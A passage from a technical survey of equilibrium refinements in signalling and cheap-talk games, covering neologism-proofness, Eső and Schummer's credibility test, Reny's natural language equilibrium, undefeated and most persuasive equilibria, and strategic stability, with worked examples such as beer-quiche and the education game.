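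Neologism-proofness has the same problem in the best-known model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. An adviser knows a number $t$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants her action to be as close as possible to $t$, while the adviser wants it close to $t+0.1$, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. There are two equilibrium outcomes. In one, the adviser reveals nothing and the receiver chooses 0.5. In the other, he reveals whether $t$ is above or below 0.3, and she chooses 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below. The cutoff is 0.3 because an adviser with $t=0.3$ wants 0.4, which is equally far from both actions.

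Suppose the adviser in the second equilibrium instead announces that $t$ is above 0.633. A receiver who believes him chooses the middle of that range, about 0.817. At $t=0.633$ the adviser wants 0.733, halfway between 0.65 and 0.817, so he is indifferent between the two. He gains from the announcement if $t$ is higher and loses if it is lower, which makes it credible. The same reasoning eliminates the uninformative equilibrium, where the credible announcement is that $t$ is above 0.533. Lai and Lim note that no equilibrium outcome of the standard form of this model is neologism-proof.

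Matthew Rabin proposed a more cautious definition in 1990. As Kreps and Sobel describe it, a statement is credible only if being believed would give every type it describes its best possible payoff. The receiver's best response must also stay the same when she allows for the other types that might make the statement. An equilibrium fails if some type could gain from a credible statement. Rabin proved that at least one equilibrium always survives in finite games where messages do not directly affect payoffs.

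His definition still rules out the revealing equilibrium in Game 1, because the neutral action gives both types their highest possible payoff. It doesn't rule out the adviser's equilibria using the announcements above. Most types above 0.633 want some action other than 0.817, so announcing that $t$ is above 0.633 doesn't give all of them their best payoff.

### Two readings of one message

A single unused message can have more than one credible reading. In an example from van Damme's *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991), the sender has a safe message that gives him 2 and the receiver 5, whatever his type. If he sends the other message, the receiver has to guess which of two types he is. They each get 3 if she guesses correctly and nothing otherwise.

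In the equilibrium where both types play safe, the receiver could take the other message to mean either "I am the first type" or "I am the second type". In each case, only the type named gains by sending it. Both announcements are therefore credible, so this is not a perfect sequential equilibrium. But if she thinks the two types are equally likely to have sent the message and guesses at random, each type expects a payoff of 1.5 from sending it and prefers to play safe.

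Rejecting the equilibrium requires the sender and receiver to agree on one of the two readings, but they have no basis in the game for choosing one. Van Damme concludes that perfect sequential equilibrium assumes the players can coordinate and therefore actually communicate, so it is more than a theory of independent choices. He adds that the receiver has no reason to help, because she gets 5 if the sender plays safe and at most 3 otherwise.

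### Credible whatever the receiver believes about the group

Eső and Schummer respond to both difficulties by changing the definition of a credible group. They drop the assumption that the receiver keeps the prior odds within it. The sender cannot know how she would divide her belief among the members, so each member must gain even from the response that suits him worst. For a group $C$ the condition is

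$$C=\Big\{t\in T:\ \min_{a\in BR(m,C)}u_S(t,m,a)>u^*(t)\Big\}.$$

They also require that only one group satisfy this condition for the message. If two groups did, neither could count on the receiver to attribute the message to it rather than to the other. An equilibrium is vulnerable to a credible deviation if some off-path message has exactly one such group.

Van Damme's example has two credible groups, one for each type, so the safe equilibrium is not vulnerable. In the original MBA game, the quantitative employee is the only credible group. The joint announcement does not count, because the employer might lean towards one type and choose HR or CFO. With only one credible group, the equilibrium without MBAs fails, but for a different reason than under Grossman and Perry's test. In the version where a quantitative employee gets only 1 as CFO, no group is credible and the bad equilibrium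 survives. This result seems too cautious, because the employer's belief can move far from 1/2 before she withholds the raise.

In the education game, the worst case is the belief that the worker is the lowest type in the group. A credible group therefore exists if some type would gain from being identified and no lower type would gain from being mistaken for it. In the three-type equilibrium where the low and medium types pool on zero education and the high type chooses 3.27 units, this holds for the medium type at any education between about 0.64 and 1.27 units. He gains at a wage of 2, while for a low type the burden of the education would outweigh the higher wage, and a high type already earns more. D1 also rejects this equilibrium, but only by making the employer certain that other amounts of education, such as 0.5 units, come from a medium type too. The credibility test requires her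 to be certain only at amounts where the medium type alone would gain from being identified as one.

Eső and Schummer prove that in monotonic signalling games the Riley outcome is the only one that is not vulnerable, even when low types are rare. After an announcement that the worker could be either type, the employer may suspect a low type and pay 1, so the high type cannot be sure of gaining. The education game therefore again has an equilibrium that passes the test, but it is the expensive separation that everyone would like to leave.

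Their test can also select an outcome where D1 does not. In one of their examples, the sender's type is 5 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. The sender wants the receiver's action to match his type, but her best action is 2 less than the type she expects. A message of size $m$ lowers type 2's payoff by $m$ and type 5's by only $m/2$. In one equilibrium, both types send a message of size zero and the receiver chooses 2.7. Each type loses the distance between her action and his type, which is 0.7 for type 2 and 2.3 for type 5.

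After a small costly message, the low type would gain only from some actions below 2.7, and the high type only from actions above 2.7. D1 therefore does not rank the two types, so the receiver may believe the message came from the low type and choose 0, which deters both. But if the high type identifies himself, the receiver chooses 3, and he gains as long as $m$ is below 0.6. A low type would lose at least 1 by copying him. The only credible announcement is therefore that the sender is the high type, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

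Only separation remains. The high type sends a message of size 1 and loses 2.5, and the low type sends nothing and loses 2. Both do worse than under pooling, while the receiver, who now knows the type, does better.

Eső and Schummer regard their condition as a test for one kind of fragility. They do not offer it as a general way to predict play, since in some games every equilibrium is vulnerable. With only two types, any equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion also fails their test, but with more types an equilibrium can fail either test and pass the other.

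### Letting the sender use words

Van Damme would rather include communication in the rules of the game than assume it when choosing between equilibria. That alone does not solve the problem, because receivers may ignore what the sender says. He notes that every cheap-talk refinement he surveys assumes that players accept a statement's literal meaning unless it is logically contradictory. He thinks the real challenge is to derive this trust from something else. Justified communication equilibrium, a later concept, comes from a model of learning that still assumes receivers are trusting at first.

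Philip Reny's natural language equilibrium adds a shared language to an ordinary signalling game, so the sender can speak as well as send his usual message. He makes statements about his own strategy, and because he knows what it is, any false statement is a deliberate lie. A stated strategy gives the receiver a definite belief through Bayes' rule. If the employee says "I take the MBA whatever my type", an employer who believes him keeps her prior of 1/2. If he says he takes it only when he is quantitative, she is certain that he is. If he says he always takes it when quantitative and half the time otherwise, she puts the probability at 2/3. In perfect sequential equilibrium, the receiver has to work out $K$ herself, but here the sender can tell her.

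Under the convention about trust, the receiver believes an off-path statement unless she can see it as a rational attempt to deceive. In the quiche equilibrium, a sender could order beer and say that he drinks it only when he is surly. This would be a lie if he also drank beer as a wimp, but a wimp gets at most 2 from beer and already gets 3 from quiche, so the receiver cannot see the statement as a rational lie. She therefore believes him and does not fight him, and the equilibrium fails.

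In the beer equilibrium, suppose someone orders quiche and says that he eats it only when he is surly. If the receiver believed him, a wimp could get 3 instead of 2 by saying the same thing. She may therefore treat the statement as an attempt to deceive her and duel him. A wimp who honestly said that he eats quiche only when he is a wimp would face a duel and get 1, so neither statement upsets the equilibrium.

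Reny recalls in *Natural Language Equilibrium II* that, for all but exceptional payoffs, this convention leaves only outcomes that are stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, meaning that they survive every small perturbation of play. The result helps make sense of this very technical definition. An unstable outcome fails because the sender could say something that the receiver would have no good reason to doubt.

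The convention still leaves considerable room for doubt, because a lie may be rational only if the receiver does not take it literally. In van Damme's guessing game, suppose the sender gives up the safe payoff and says that he does so only when he is the first type. A second type could say the same, hoping that the receiver would see through it and guess "second", so she can see the statement as a rational lie. In Game 2, the first type loses nothing by claiming to be the second if the receiver ignores all claims, so the receiver has an excuse to keep ignoring them.

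The stronger convention in Reny's follow-up also requires the receiver to believe a statement unless believing it would let a sender profit by using it to deceive her. In the guessing game, a second type who makes the first type's statement and is believed gets 0 instead of 2. The receiver therefore has to believe the statement, and the first type abandons the safe option. In Game 2, she has to believe a sender who says he is the second type, because a first type who said so would get 0 instead of 50. The uninformative equilibrium fails, which illustrates Reny's result that the stronger convention can eliminate equilibria even in games of pure communication.

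Reny's first convention and Farrell's test both apply to unexpected statements, so the words that players use in equilibrium can still mean anything. Streb and Torrens (2013), in *Meaningful Talk*, extend literal meaning to those words. In their model, the receiver first decodes what the sender has said. When she updates her prior, she can only believe the literal meaning or disregard it. This restricts beliefs on and off the equilibrium path and rules out codes in which "yes" means "no", which the standard model treats as equally good languages.

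## Does the test undermine the equilibrium it is applied to?

Cho and Kreps reported Stiglitz's objection that their intuitive criterion takes the equilibrium payoffs as given even when its conclusion would lead some types to abandon the equilibrium. If the other types then follow them, their reason for leaving can disappear.

### Following the deviation through

Suppose that one worker in ten is a low type in the two-type education game, and that both types choose zero education and earn the average productivity of 1.9. Both would do worse in the Riley outcome, which gives the high type 1.5 and the low type 1. A worker who acquires 0.15 units of education could get at most 1.85 if he is a low type and 1.925 if he is a high type, so only a high type could gain by doing so. Under the intuitive criterion, the employer must therefore believe that he is a high type and pay him 2. High types then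 deviate, and the pooling equilibrium fails.

Now suppose the employer expects this deviation. She concludes that a worker who stays at zero is a low type, and pays him 1. The low type would rather have 1.85, so he acquires 0.15 units too. The employer can no longer tell the types apart, and the wage for 0.15 units falls to 1.9. The high type ends up with 1.825, less than he had before the deviation.

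| Who chooses 0.15 units | Wage at zero | Wage at 0.15 | Low type gets | High type gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| High types | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.925 |
| Everyone | – | 1.9 | 1.75 | 1.825 |

Zeng traces the problem to two inconsistent beliefs. The employer is certain that only high types choose 0.15 units, but still believes that nine in ten workers without education are high types. If she corrects the second belief to fit the first, behaviour changes again, and once beliefs and choices are consistent, they form a different equilibrium. Wolitzky states the objection in terms of the speech that motivates the criterion. If players can make such speeches, the model should include them and what the receiver infers from them. The receiver would presumably also infer something when the sender makes no speech.

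Plain dominance avoids the objection because it doesn't use equilibrium payoffs. Divinity, D1, Grossman and Perry's test and Farrell's test for cheap talk all use them, so they are open to the objection. Zeng discusses a game of Farrell's in which, in the only equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing and takes a neutral action. The first type gets 0 from that action and would get 2 if the receiver identified him. The second type gets 2 from the neutral action, 1 if the receiver mistakes him for the first type and 0 if she identifies him. The first type can credibly announce "I am the first type", because the second type would fall from 2 to 1 by copying him, so the equilibrium is not neologism-proof. But if first types always made the announcement, anyone who kept quiet would reveal himself as a second type and get 0. He would rather copy the announcement and get 1, and then the receiver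 would learn nothing from it.

The same exercise does not support the quiche equilibrium in the breakfast game. If surly senders switch to beer, only wimps still eat quiche, so the receiver duels quiche-eaters. A wimp now gets 1 from quiche and could get 2 from beer, so he switches too. With everyone drinking beer, the receiver's belief returns to 0.1 and she duels no one. The surly sender gets 3, as he hoped when he deviated. Stiglitz's objection therefore applies to the education game but not to the breakfast game, which made the criterion popular.

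### Is it enough that someone would leave?

Defenders of the criterion can reply that it is only meant to test whether a proposed equilibrium is self-enforcing. An equilibrium is supposed to be a plan that nobody wants to abandon when everyone expects everyone else to follow it. If high types would abandon pooling under those conditions, pooling fails, regardless of how play changes afterwards. Game theorists reject ordinary strategy profiles in the same way, by finding one player who could gain by deviating while the others keep their strategies.

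The reply works if pooling is an established practice and the deviation is a surprise. The employer has been paying 1.9 to workers without education, and one unusual applicant gives her no reason to stop. Low types can still count on 1.9, so she can rightly infer that they would not want 0.15 units of education. But the high type gains only if the employer follows the argument about what his education means. If she can work it out, low types can too, and they can foresee what will happen to the wage for workers without education. The criterion assumes that the high type and the employer reason about the deviation, but that low types behave as before and the employer still sets the wage for workers without education as before. That is hard to accept when the equilibrium is supposed to be what rational players would deduce before the game starts.

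The reply also defends only part of what economists usually conclude from the test. It argues that pooling would break down, but economists mostly use the test to argue that workers will end up at the Riley outcome. Kreps and Sobel note that the test's formal support from strategic stability applies only "in spirit" when the sender can choose from a continuum.

Stiglitz's objection does not establish that pooling on zero is correct, either. When both types have 0.15 units, the same test gives high types a reason to move to 0.30, and low types a reason to follow. After five such steps from zero, everyone has 0.75 units, the high type gets 1.525 and the low type 1.15. Each step looks profitable to the high type when he takes it but leaves both types worse off. Whether they could return to zero depends on what the employer would believe about a worker with no education, which by then is an off-path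 belief.

### The cost of a few low types

The objection has most force when low types are rare.

| Share of low types | Pooling on zero, each type | Riley outcome, high type |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.999 | 1.5 |
| None | 2 | 2 |

In the Riley outcome, the high type's payoff stays at 1.5 until the last low type disappears, then jumps to 2. Zeng notes that the Riley outcome generally has such a jump for any finite number of types. The pooling payoff instead rises smoothly to 2.

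A modeller can also avoid the objection by changing the game so that the receiver never has to interpret a message nobody sends. Wolitzky lists models in which the receiver sees messages with some noise, models in which players learn from experience, and a 2021 model by Tommaso Denti in which the receiver must pay to observe the message. Denti assumes that less informative observation always costs less. In the breakfast game, if everyone ate quiche, the receiver would learn nothing by looking, so she would not pay to look. Without looking, she could not punish beer-drinkers, so surly senders would order beer. Denti's model has no equilibrium in which surly senders ever eat quiche.

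Universal beer-drinking fails for the same reason. Wimps would switch to quiche if the receiver wasn't watching. When the cost of observation is low enough, just enough wimps eat quiche to make observing worthwhile for the receiver. As that cost goes to zero, so does the share of wimps who eat quiche, and play approaches the beer equilibrium. This argument reaches the usual answer without assuming that the wimp can count on his payoff of 3.

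### Undefeated equilibrium

George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite examined the logical foundations of these refinements in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993). They proposed that the receiver should instead interpret an off-path message as an attempt to play a different equilibrium, in which some types send that message and prefer the result.

Let $u^*(t)$ be type $t$'s payoff in the equilibrium under examination and $u'(t)$ its payoff in an alternative equilibrium. Let $m$ be a message that no type sends in the first equilibrium, and let $K$ be the set of types that send it in the alternative. The alternative defeats the first equilibrium if

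$$u'(t)\ge u^*(t)\ \text{ for every } t\in K,\qquad u'(t)>u^*(t)\ \text{ for some } t\in K,$$

and the first equilibrium relies on a belief after $m$ that does not fit this reading. The fitting belief is the prior restricted to $K$, except that indifferent types may count for less than their full share. An equilibrium is undefeated if no other equilibrium defeats it.

With 10% low types, this definition rejects the Riley outcome. In another equilibrium, both types choose 0.1 units of education, and the low type gets 1.8 and the high type 1.85. Both prefer this to the Riley outcome, in which nobody chooses 0.1 units. An employer who sees 0.1 units should therefore pay 1.9, since the worker could be either type, and at that wage both types would deviate from the Riley outcome. Pooling on zero in turn defeats pooling on 0.1, because it gives both types 1.9.

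No other equilibrium defeats pooling on zero. An employer who sees 0.15 units cannot conclude that the worker is a high type, because there is no equilibrium in which only high types choose 0.15. Grossman and Perry's test rejects pooling because it allows the employer to draw that conclusion. When low types are a majority, however, the high type prefers the Riley outcome, which then defeats pooling.

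Streb, who makes a similar proposal, compares the requirement to a change in the German constitution. In the Weimar Republic, a vote of no confidence was enough to bring down a government, whereas today the opposition also needs a majority for a successor. There is some evidence that people reason this way. In an experiment about a firm and an outside investor, Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, found that undefeated equilibrium predicted choices better than the intuitive criterion.

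### Where it gives too many answers, or none

Undefeated equilibrium does not eliminate the quiche equilibrium. Beer is the off-path breakfast there, and both types drink it in the alternative equilibrium. The surly sender would gain from the change, but the wimp's payoff would fall from 3 to 2, so the beer equilibrium does not defeat the quiche equilibrium. The beer equilibrium also survives, because the surly sender would lose from a change to quiche. Under the definition, the wimp's preference for quiche is a reason not to read beer as a move to the beer equilibrium, although he would switch to beer if the surly sender did.

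The same difficulty arises in the three-type education game with productivities of 1, 2 and 3 and priors of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. Three of its equilibria are relevant here.

| Equilibrium | Low type gets | Medium type gets | High type gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses zero | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Riley outcome | 1 | 1.50 | 2 |
| Medium and high types share 1.69 units | 1 | 1.85 | 2.13 |

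In the last of these, the medium and high types share a message, and the employer pays them their average productivity of 2.69. Zeng gives their education level as 1.1, but at that level a low type could copy them and get 1.59 instead of 1. The payoffs he reports, 1.85 and 2.13, correspond to an education level of 1.69, which is just enough to deter the low type. This equilibrium defeats the Riley outcome because the medium and high types both gain. Compared with this equilibrium, pooling on zero is better for the medium type and worse for the high type, so neither defeats the other, and both are undefeated.

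Streb's version eliminates more equilibria. It excludes the types that would lose by moving to the alternative equilibrium and lets the others deviate. In the breakfast game, it excludes the wimp after beer, so the quiche equilibrium fails. But wimps do drink beer in the alternative equilibrium, and Streb acknowledges that the types that want to deviate may not be the ones that end up sending the message. With three types of worker, this brings back Stiglitz's problem. Starting from pooling on zero, the rule excludes the medium type at 1.69 units because he prefers pooling. The employer must then pay 3 to anyone with 1.69 units, and at that wage the medium type gets 2.15 and wants to deviate.

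In some games, every equilibrium is defeated. Mailath and his co-authors devised one such game, with three equally likely types and four equilibria, in which the sender can take a safe option that pays 2 or send one of three other messages.

| Who sends which message | First type gets | Second type gets | Third type gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third send $m_1$, second plays safe | 5 | 2 | 4 |
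| First and second send $m_2$, third plays safe | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Second and third send $m_3$, first plays safe | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| All play safe | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second and third types both prefer the equilibrium with $m_3$ to the equilibrium with $m_1$, so the $m_3$ equilibrium defeats the $m_1$ equilibrium. The $m_2$ equilibrium defeats the $m_3$ equilibrium, and the $m_1$ equilibrium defeats the $m_2$ equilibrium. All three defeat playing safe.

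### Persuasiveness

Zeng's 2025 proposal still compares equilibria, but it no longer lets every sender of the message block the change from one to another. A type that would lose from the change does not block it if that type would want to follow once the others had switched.

Call the equilibrium under examination $\sigma$ and the challenger $\bar\sigma$, with payoffs $u^*(t)$ and $\bar u(t)$, and take a message $\bar m$ that some types send in the challenger. Divide those types into a group that does at least as well in the challenger, with at least one type strictly better off, and a group that does worse. The message triggers an unraveling if one can put the losing types in an order such that, for every losing type $t$ and every message $m'$ that it sends in $\sigma$,

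$$\bar u(t)\ \ge\ \max_{a}\,u_S(t,m',a),$$

where $a$ ranges over the receiver's best responses to $m'$ after she has removed from her belief the first group and all losing types that come before $t$ in the order. Each loser, in other words, finds that staying has become no better than leaving. The challenger is then more persuasive than $\sigma$. An equilibrium is most persuasive if it is more persuasive than every other equilibrium that gives the sender different payoffs.

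In the quiche equilibrium, surly senders would gain by moving to the challenger, in which everyone drinks beer. Once they switch, anyone still eating quiche must be a wimp and gets 1. Beer would give a wimp 2, so wimps switch too. The reverse challenge fails because, if wimps leave the beer equilibrium for quiche, only surly senders still drink beer, so the receiver spares them and they keep their 3. Beer is therefore the most persuasive equilibrium.

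In the three-type game, the high type gains slightly by leaving the pool at zero for 1.69 units. Only the low and medium types then remain at zero, and the wage there falls to 1.36. The medium type follows because he would get 1.85 by doing so. The high type gains either way, since the employer would pay even more for 1.69 units if the medium type stayed at zero. The equilibrium in which the two types share 1.69 units is therefore more persuasive than pooling on zero. It also beats the Riley outcome, since both types gain immediately by moving from that outcome to 1.69 units.

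Zeng proves that this pattern is general in monotone signalling games for equilibria in which no type randomises, under assumptions much like those Cho and Sobel used for D1. The most persuasive equilibrium is the lexicographically maximal one, which is selected from the equilibria that are best for the highest type, then from those among them that are best for the next type down, and so on. Its payoffs are always unique, and under one more condition its outcome is unique for almost every prior.

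The main argument is by contradiction. Consider the highest type that strictly prefers the lexicographically maximal equilibrium to some rival, and the message he sends in the maximal equilibrium. Among the types that send this message, those above some cutoff gain from moving from the rival to the maximal equilibrium, and those below it lose. The losers also leave the rival, starting with the highest. If one of them preferred to stay, the types up to and including him could form an equilibrium among themselves that gave him a higher payoff than the maximal one does. Adding the higher types back without making them worse off would then give an equilibrium that ranks above the maximal one, which is impossible.

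In the two-type game, the high type now gets the larger of 1.5 and $2-p$, where $p$ is the share of low types, so his payoff no longer jumps when the last low type disappears. Zeng also claims an advantage in insurance markets. Existing theory tends to select the Riley outcome when informed customers propose contracts and, for some priors, a pooling outcome when uninformed companies do. Martin Hellwig asked in 1987 why the order of moves should matter so much when the intuitions behind the two selections look alike. The discrepancy disappears under persuasiveness, provided companies cannot use one contract to subsidise another.

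The table compares the criteria on the equilibria described so far. "Discrete" is the two-type education game in which workers can choose only 0 or 1.2 units and the types are equally common. "MBA" is the version of the employment game in which neither type wants the employer to identify him.

| Game | Intuitive criterion | D1 | Perfect sequential | Undefeated | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
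| Two types, few low | Riley | Riley | none | pool on zero | pool on zero |
| Two types, mostly low | Riley | Riley | Riley | Riley | Riley |
| Three types | Riley; low and medium pool | Riley | none | pool on zero; top two pool | top two pool |
| Discrete | all three | all three | all three | all three | pool on zero |
| Beer and quiche | beer | beer | beer | both | beer |
| MBA | both | both | everyone takes it | everyone takes it | everyone takes it |
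| Three-type cycle | all four | all four | none | none | none |

### What persuasiveness leaves unsettled

The last column impressively has a single answer in every row but one, but some of the answers are open to question. In the three-type game, the high type gains 0.03 by leaving the pool at zero, while the medium type loses 0.25, the low type loses 1.10, and the average worker's payoff falls from 2.10 to 1.68. Anyone who found it strange that a tiny gain for high types could break up pooling under the intuitive criterion has the same reason to object here. Persuasiveness answers Stiglitz's complaint about consistency, since the high type does end up with his gain, but it gives no weight to the other types' losses.

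The discrete game raises a different doubt. Separation gives the high type 1.4 and the low type 1, while pooling on zero education would give both 1.5. None of the other criteria can reject the separating equilibrium, because workers choose both available amounts of education in it and there is no off-path message to interpret. Persuasiveness can, because Zeng has the employer realise "by introspection" that high types would prefer pooling, and reinterpret zero education accordingly. But if separation is an established practice, the employer has seen many workers without education, and all of them were low types. She would have to set aside good evidence in favour of an argument about what workers would like. Persuasiveness is easier to defend as a prediction for players with no history, where the intuitive criterion is weakest.

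It can also select too many equilibria. A coordination game that Zeng credits to Kreps works much like van Damme's guessing game, but the sender gets only 0.1 from playing safe and 1 from a correct guess. In one equilibrium only the first type takes the risk, and in another only the second type does. Each of these equilibria is more persuasive than the other, and both are more persuasive than playing safe. In cheap talk, persuasiveness gives sensible answers in Farrell's small examples but cannot single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's adviser model.

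In the three-type cycle, each of the three equilibria with a risky message is more persuasive than one of the others, so none is most persuasive. Zeng suggests that players might sensibly choose the equilibrium where everyone plays safe, which is the least persuasive of the four. The first type gets his 5 from $m_1$ only if the third type sends it too, but the third type would rather be in the equilibrium with $m_3$. A receiver who sees $m_1$ may therefore suspect the first type alone, and her response would leave him with −2. Zeng also suggests playing safe in the coordination game, where a receiver unsure which reading is right would guess at random. Both suggestions are plausible, but they reverse the ranking the criterion was meant to provide, and Zeng leaves open whether they extend to other games.

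## Does robustness to every small mistake settle the matter?

Most of the criteria so far depend on a theory of why the sender deviated, and some of them reject every equilibrium of certain games. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, instead asked which equilibria would survive any small mistakes the players might make. Their criterion, strategic stability, always keeps at least one set of equilibria. It also implies the intuitive criterion, D1 and their relatives, although its definition does not mention reasons for deviating.

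### One pattern of mistakes, or all of them

Sequential equilibrium lets the analyst choose whichever mistakes suit the equilibrium. To support the quiche equilibrium, the analyst assumes that wimps drink beer by accident far more often than surly types do. Suppose instead that one surly sender in a hundred drinks beer by mistake, but only one wimp in ten thousand. If nobody drinks beer on purpose, a beer-drinker has about a 0.1% chance of being a wimp, so the receiver won't duel, and every surly sender prefers beer. Surly senders will choose quiche only if the receiver is willing to duel beer-drinkers, which again requires wimps to drink beer at least nine times as often as surly types. About 9% of wimps would therefore have to choose beer on purpose, but none will, because beer gives a wimp at most 2 and quiche gives him almost 3. With these mistakes, the game has no equilibrium close to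 the quiche equilibrium, however rare the mistakes become.

The beer equilibrium survives the corresponding test. Suppose 1% of each type eat quiche by mistake. If nobody else ate quiche, the receiver would not duel a quiche-eater, and wimps would then want quiche. But if 9% of wimps eat quiche, most of them on purpose, a quiche-eater is equally likely to be either type, and the receiver is willing to duel half the time. A wimp then gets 2 from either breakfast, so he is willing to randomise. If the mistake rate falls to 0.1%, the share of wimps who eat quiche falls to 0.9%, and play approaches the beer equilibrium. If instead wimps make the mistake more than nine times as often as surly types, the receiver duels every quiche-eater.

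Her response to quiche therefore depends on who makes the mistakes. She duels half the time under one pattern and always under another, and no single plan is close to both. In 1981 Akira Okada had proposed that one equilibrium should withstand all small mistakes, but the breakfast game has no such equilibrium. Kohlberg and Mertens instead made their solution a set. A closed set of Nash equilibria is stable if

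1. every game with small enough mistakes has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and
2. no smaller closed set has this property.

In their definition, a mistake means that a player uses each of his complete plans for the game with at least some small probability. The breakfast game's stable set contains two equilibria. Everyone drinks beer in both, but the receiver duels quiche-eaters half the time in one and always in the other.

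### How mistakes lead back to motives

Banks and Sobel translated stability into a restriction on beliefs for signalling games with all but exceptional payoffs, and Cho and Kreps found a similar translation. Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, gives a slightly simpler version. Take an equilibrium outcome and an off-path message $m$. For every belief $\mu$ about the type, there must be another belief $\nu$, a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a response $r$ that is best for the receiver when she believes $\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu$, such that

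$$u_S(t,m,r)\le u^*(t)\quad\text{for every type } t,$$

$$u_S(t,m,r)=u^*(t)\quad\text{whenever } \alpha<1 \text{ and } \nu(t)>0.$$

The belief $\mu$ describes who sends $m$ by mistake, and the equilibrium must hold for every possible $\mu$. The belief $\nu$ describes who sends $m$ on purpose. These deliberate senders can correct the receiver's belief, as wimps do in the beer equilibrium, but only if they are exactly indifferent between $m$ and their equilibrium message, and no type may gain by sending $m$.

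The standard tests now follow. Call a type implausible if the never-a-weak-best-response test (NWBR) excludes it, meaning that any best response that left it indifferent would benefit some other type. Let $\mu$ put all its probability on the remaining types. The response $r$ must deter every type, so no implausible type can be indifferent to it, and $\nu$ must also give implausible types probability zero. The receiver's combined belief therefore gives them probability zero, and her response still supports the equilibrium. The intuitive criterion, D1 and D2 exclude only types that NWBR also excludes, so the same argument covers them.

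A stable equilibrium must survive every pattern of mistakes, including one in which only plausible types make them. This doesn't mean the receiver ought to expect that pattern. The quiche equilibrium fails because it would not survive if surly types made most of the mistakes, whether or not they do.

This helps explain the odd example from Banks's thesis in which NWBR excludes the second type, and the equilibrium then fails because that same type wants to deviate. The result makes sense as a finding about robustness, though it is perverse as advice to a receiver about whom to suspect. If first types make nearly all the mistakes, the receiver's response makes second types want to deviate. Play can settle near the old equilibrium only if second types are indifferent about deviating, but the only response that makes them indifferent would make first types want to deviate.

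Stability can also reject equilibria that pass all these tests. Suppose the payoffs in the MBA game change so that each employee most dislikes the job that his employer would think suited him. A quantitative employee gets 1 as head of HR and 0 as CFO, and the other type gets 0 and 1. A raise is still worth 3 and no MBA is worth 2. In one equilibrium, nobody takes the MBA. If the employer would respond to an MBA with a raise with probability $q$ and the HR job otherwise, the quantitative employee gains from the MBA when $q$ exceeds 1/2 and the other type when $q$ exceeds 2/3. If she mixes the raise with the CFO job instead, the thresholds are swapped. None of the tests excludes either type, so the equilibrium passes them.

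But if both types take the MBA by mistake equally often, the employer gives graduates a raise, and everyone wants the degree. She would sometimes offer the HR job only if extra non-quantitative employees took the MBA on purpose. They are willing to do so only if $q$ is 2/3, but then a quantitative employee expects a payoff of 7/3 and strictly prefers the degree. The CFO job has the same problem with the types reversed. The equilibrium survives if almost all the mistakes come from one type, but it fails when the two types make them at similar rates.

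With the original payoffs, however, the equilibrium without MBAs is stable. If too many quantitative employees take the MBA by mistake, non-quantitative employees can join them until the employer is willing to choose HR half the time and a raise the other half. Non-quantitative employees then get exactly 2 and quantitative ones get 1.5, so play stays near the old equilibrium. Stability keeps this equilibrium, which Grossman and Perry's test and Eső and Schummer's both reject, even though everyone would be better off if all employees took the MBA.

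### Excluding moves in rounds

A year before Kohlberg and Mertens, Andrew McLennan tried to find reasonable beliefs without fixing an equilibrium first. Dilmé (2025), in *Fully Self-Justifiable Outcomes*, retells his opening example. Player 1 can stop, which gives him 2 and player 2 nothing, or go on by choosing $X$ or $Y$. Player 2 sees only that he went on, and guesses which he chose. A correct guess gives each player 1 if he chose $X$ and 3 if he chose $Y$. A wrong guess gives both nothing.

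In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 stops because player 2 would guess $X$. For that to be her best guess, she must think $X$ at least 75% likely. McLennan found this implausible, since $X$ gives player 1 at most 1 and he could have had 2 by stopping. He called an action useless if it is not a best choice, even tied, in any sequential equilibrium. His procedure goes in rounds:

- First find the useless actions. Here the only one is $X$.
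- Keep the sequential equilibria in which a player gives probability zero to any history that contains more useless actions than another history she cannot tell apart from it. Player 2 must now be certain of $Y$.
- Find the actions that are never best in the equilibria that remain, which here are stopping and guessing $X$. Continue until a round finds nothing new. If two histories contain equally many actions from the first round, the receiver compares those from the second, and so on.

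The only equilibrium with justifiable beliefs is the one in which player 1 chooses $Y$ and both get 3. McLennan proved that every finite game has an equilibrium with justifiable beliefs.

His procedure doesn't take one equilibrium's payoffs as given, so it avoids much of Stiglitz's objection, but it rarely excludes anything in a signalling game. For example, wimps drink beer in the beer equilibrium and surly types eat quiche in the quiche equilibrium, so neither breakfast is useless for either type, and both outcomes are justifiable.

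Rounds have more effect when the analyst holds an outcome fixed, as Cho and Kreps did. Suppose friends of the receiver replace some of the surly types and make up one sender in ten. Beer would make a friend so ill that he would never drink it. The receiver can now also give the sender a present, which is worth 2 to him in addition to the benefit of avoiding the duel. She gains 2 from giving it to a friend and loses 1 from giving it to anyone else. She would rather not duel a friend.

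If everyone eats quiche, the intuitive criterion rules out the friend as someone who would deviate to beer. It does not rule out the wimp, who could get 4 if she took him for her friend and gave him a present. She may therefore still suspect a wimp and duel him, so the quiche equilibrium passes the criterion. But once she has ruled out her friend, no remaining belief would justify a present. The wimp can then get at most 2 from beer, so a second round rules him out as well and leaves only the surly type, who deviates.

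This is the iterated intuitive criterion. Battigalli and Siniscalchi derive the same criterion from assumptions about how players reason. The other tests can also be applied in rounds. Dilmé (2025), in *Iterated exclusion of implausible types in signaling games*, proves that excluding types in any order selects the same equilibria, so an analyst can start with the types that are easiest to exclude.

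### Versions for every finite game

Stability is hard to apply even when the result is simple. Kohlberg and Mertens argued that beer is the breakfast game's stable outcome by splitting the game's Nash equilibria into two connected groups and eliminating the quiche group. Dilmé points out that a complete proof must also show that there are only two groups and that no stable set takes members from both, since stable sets need not be connected. In larger games, there may be a great many candidate sets.

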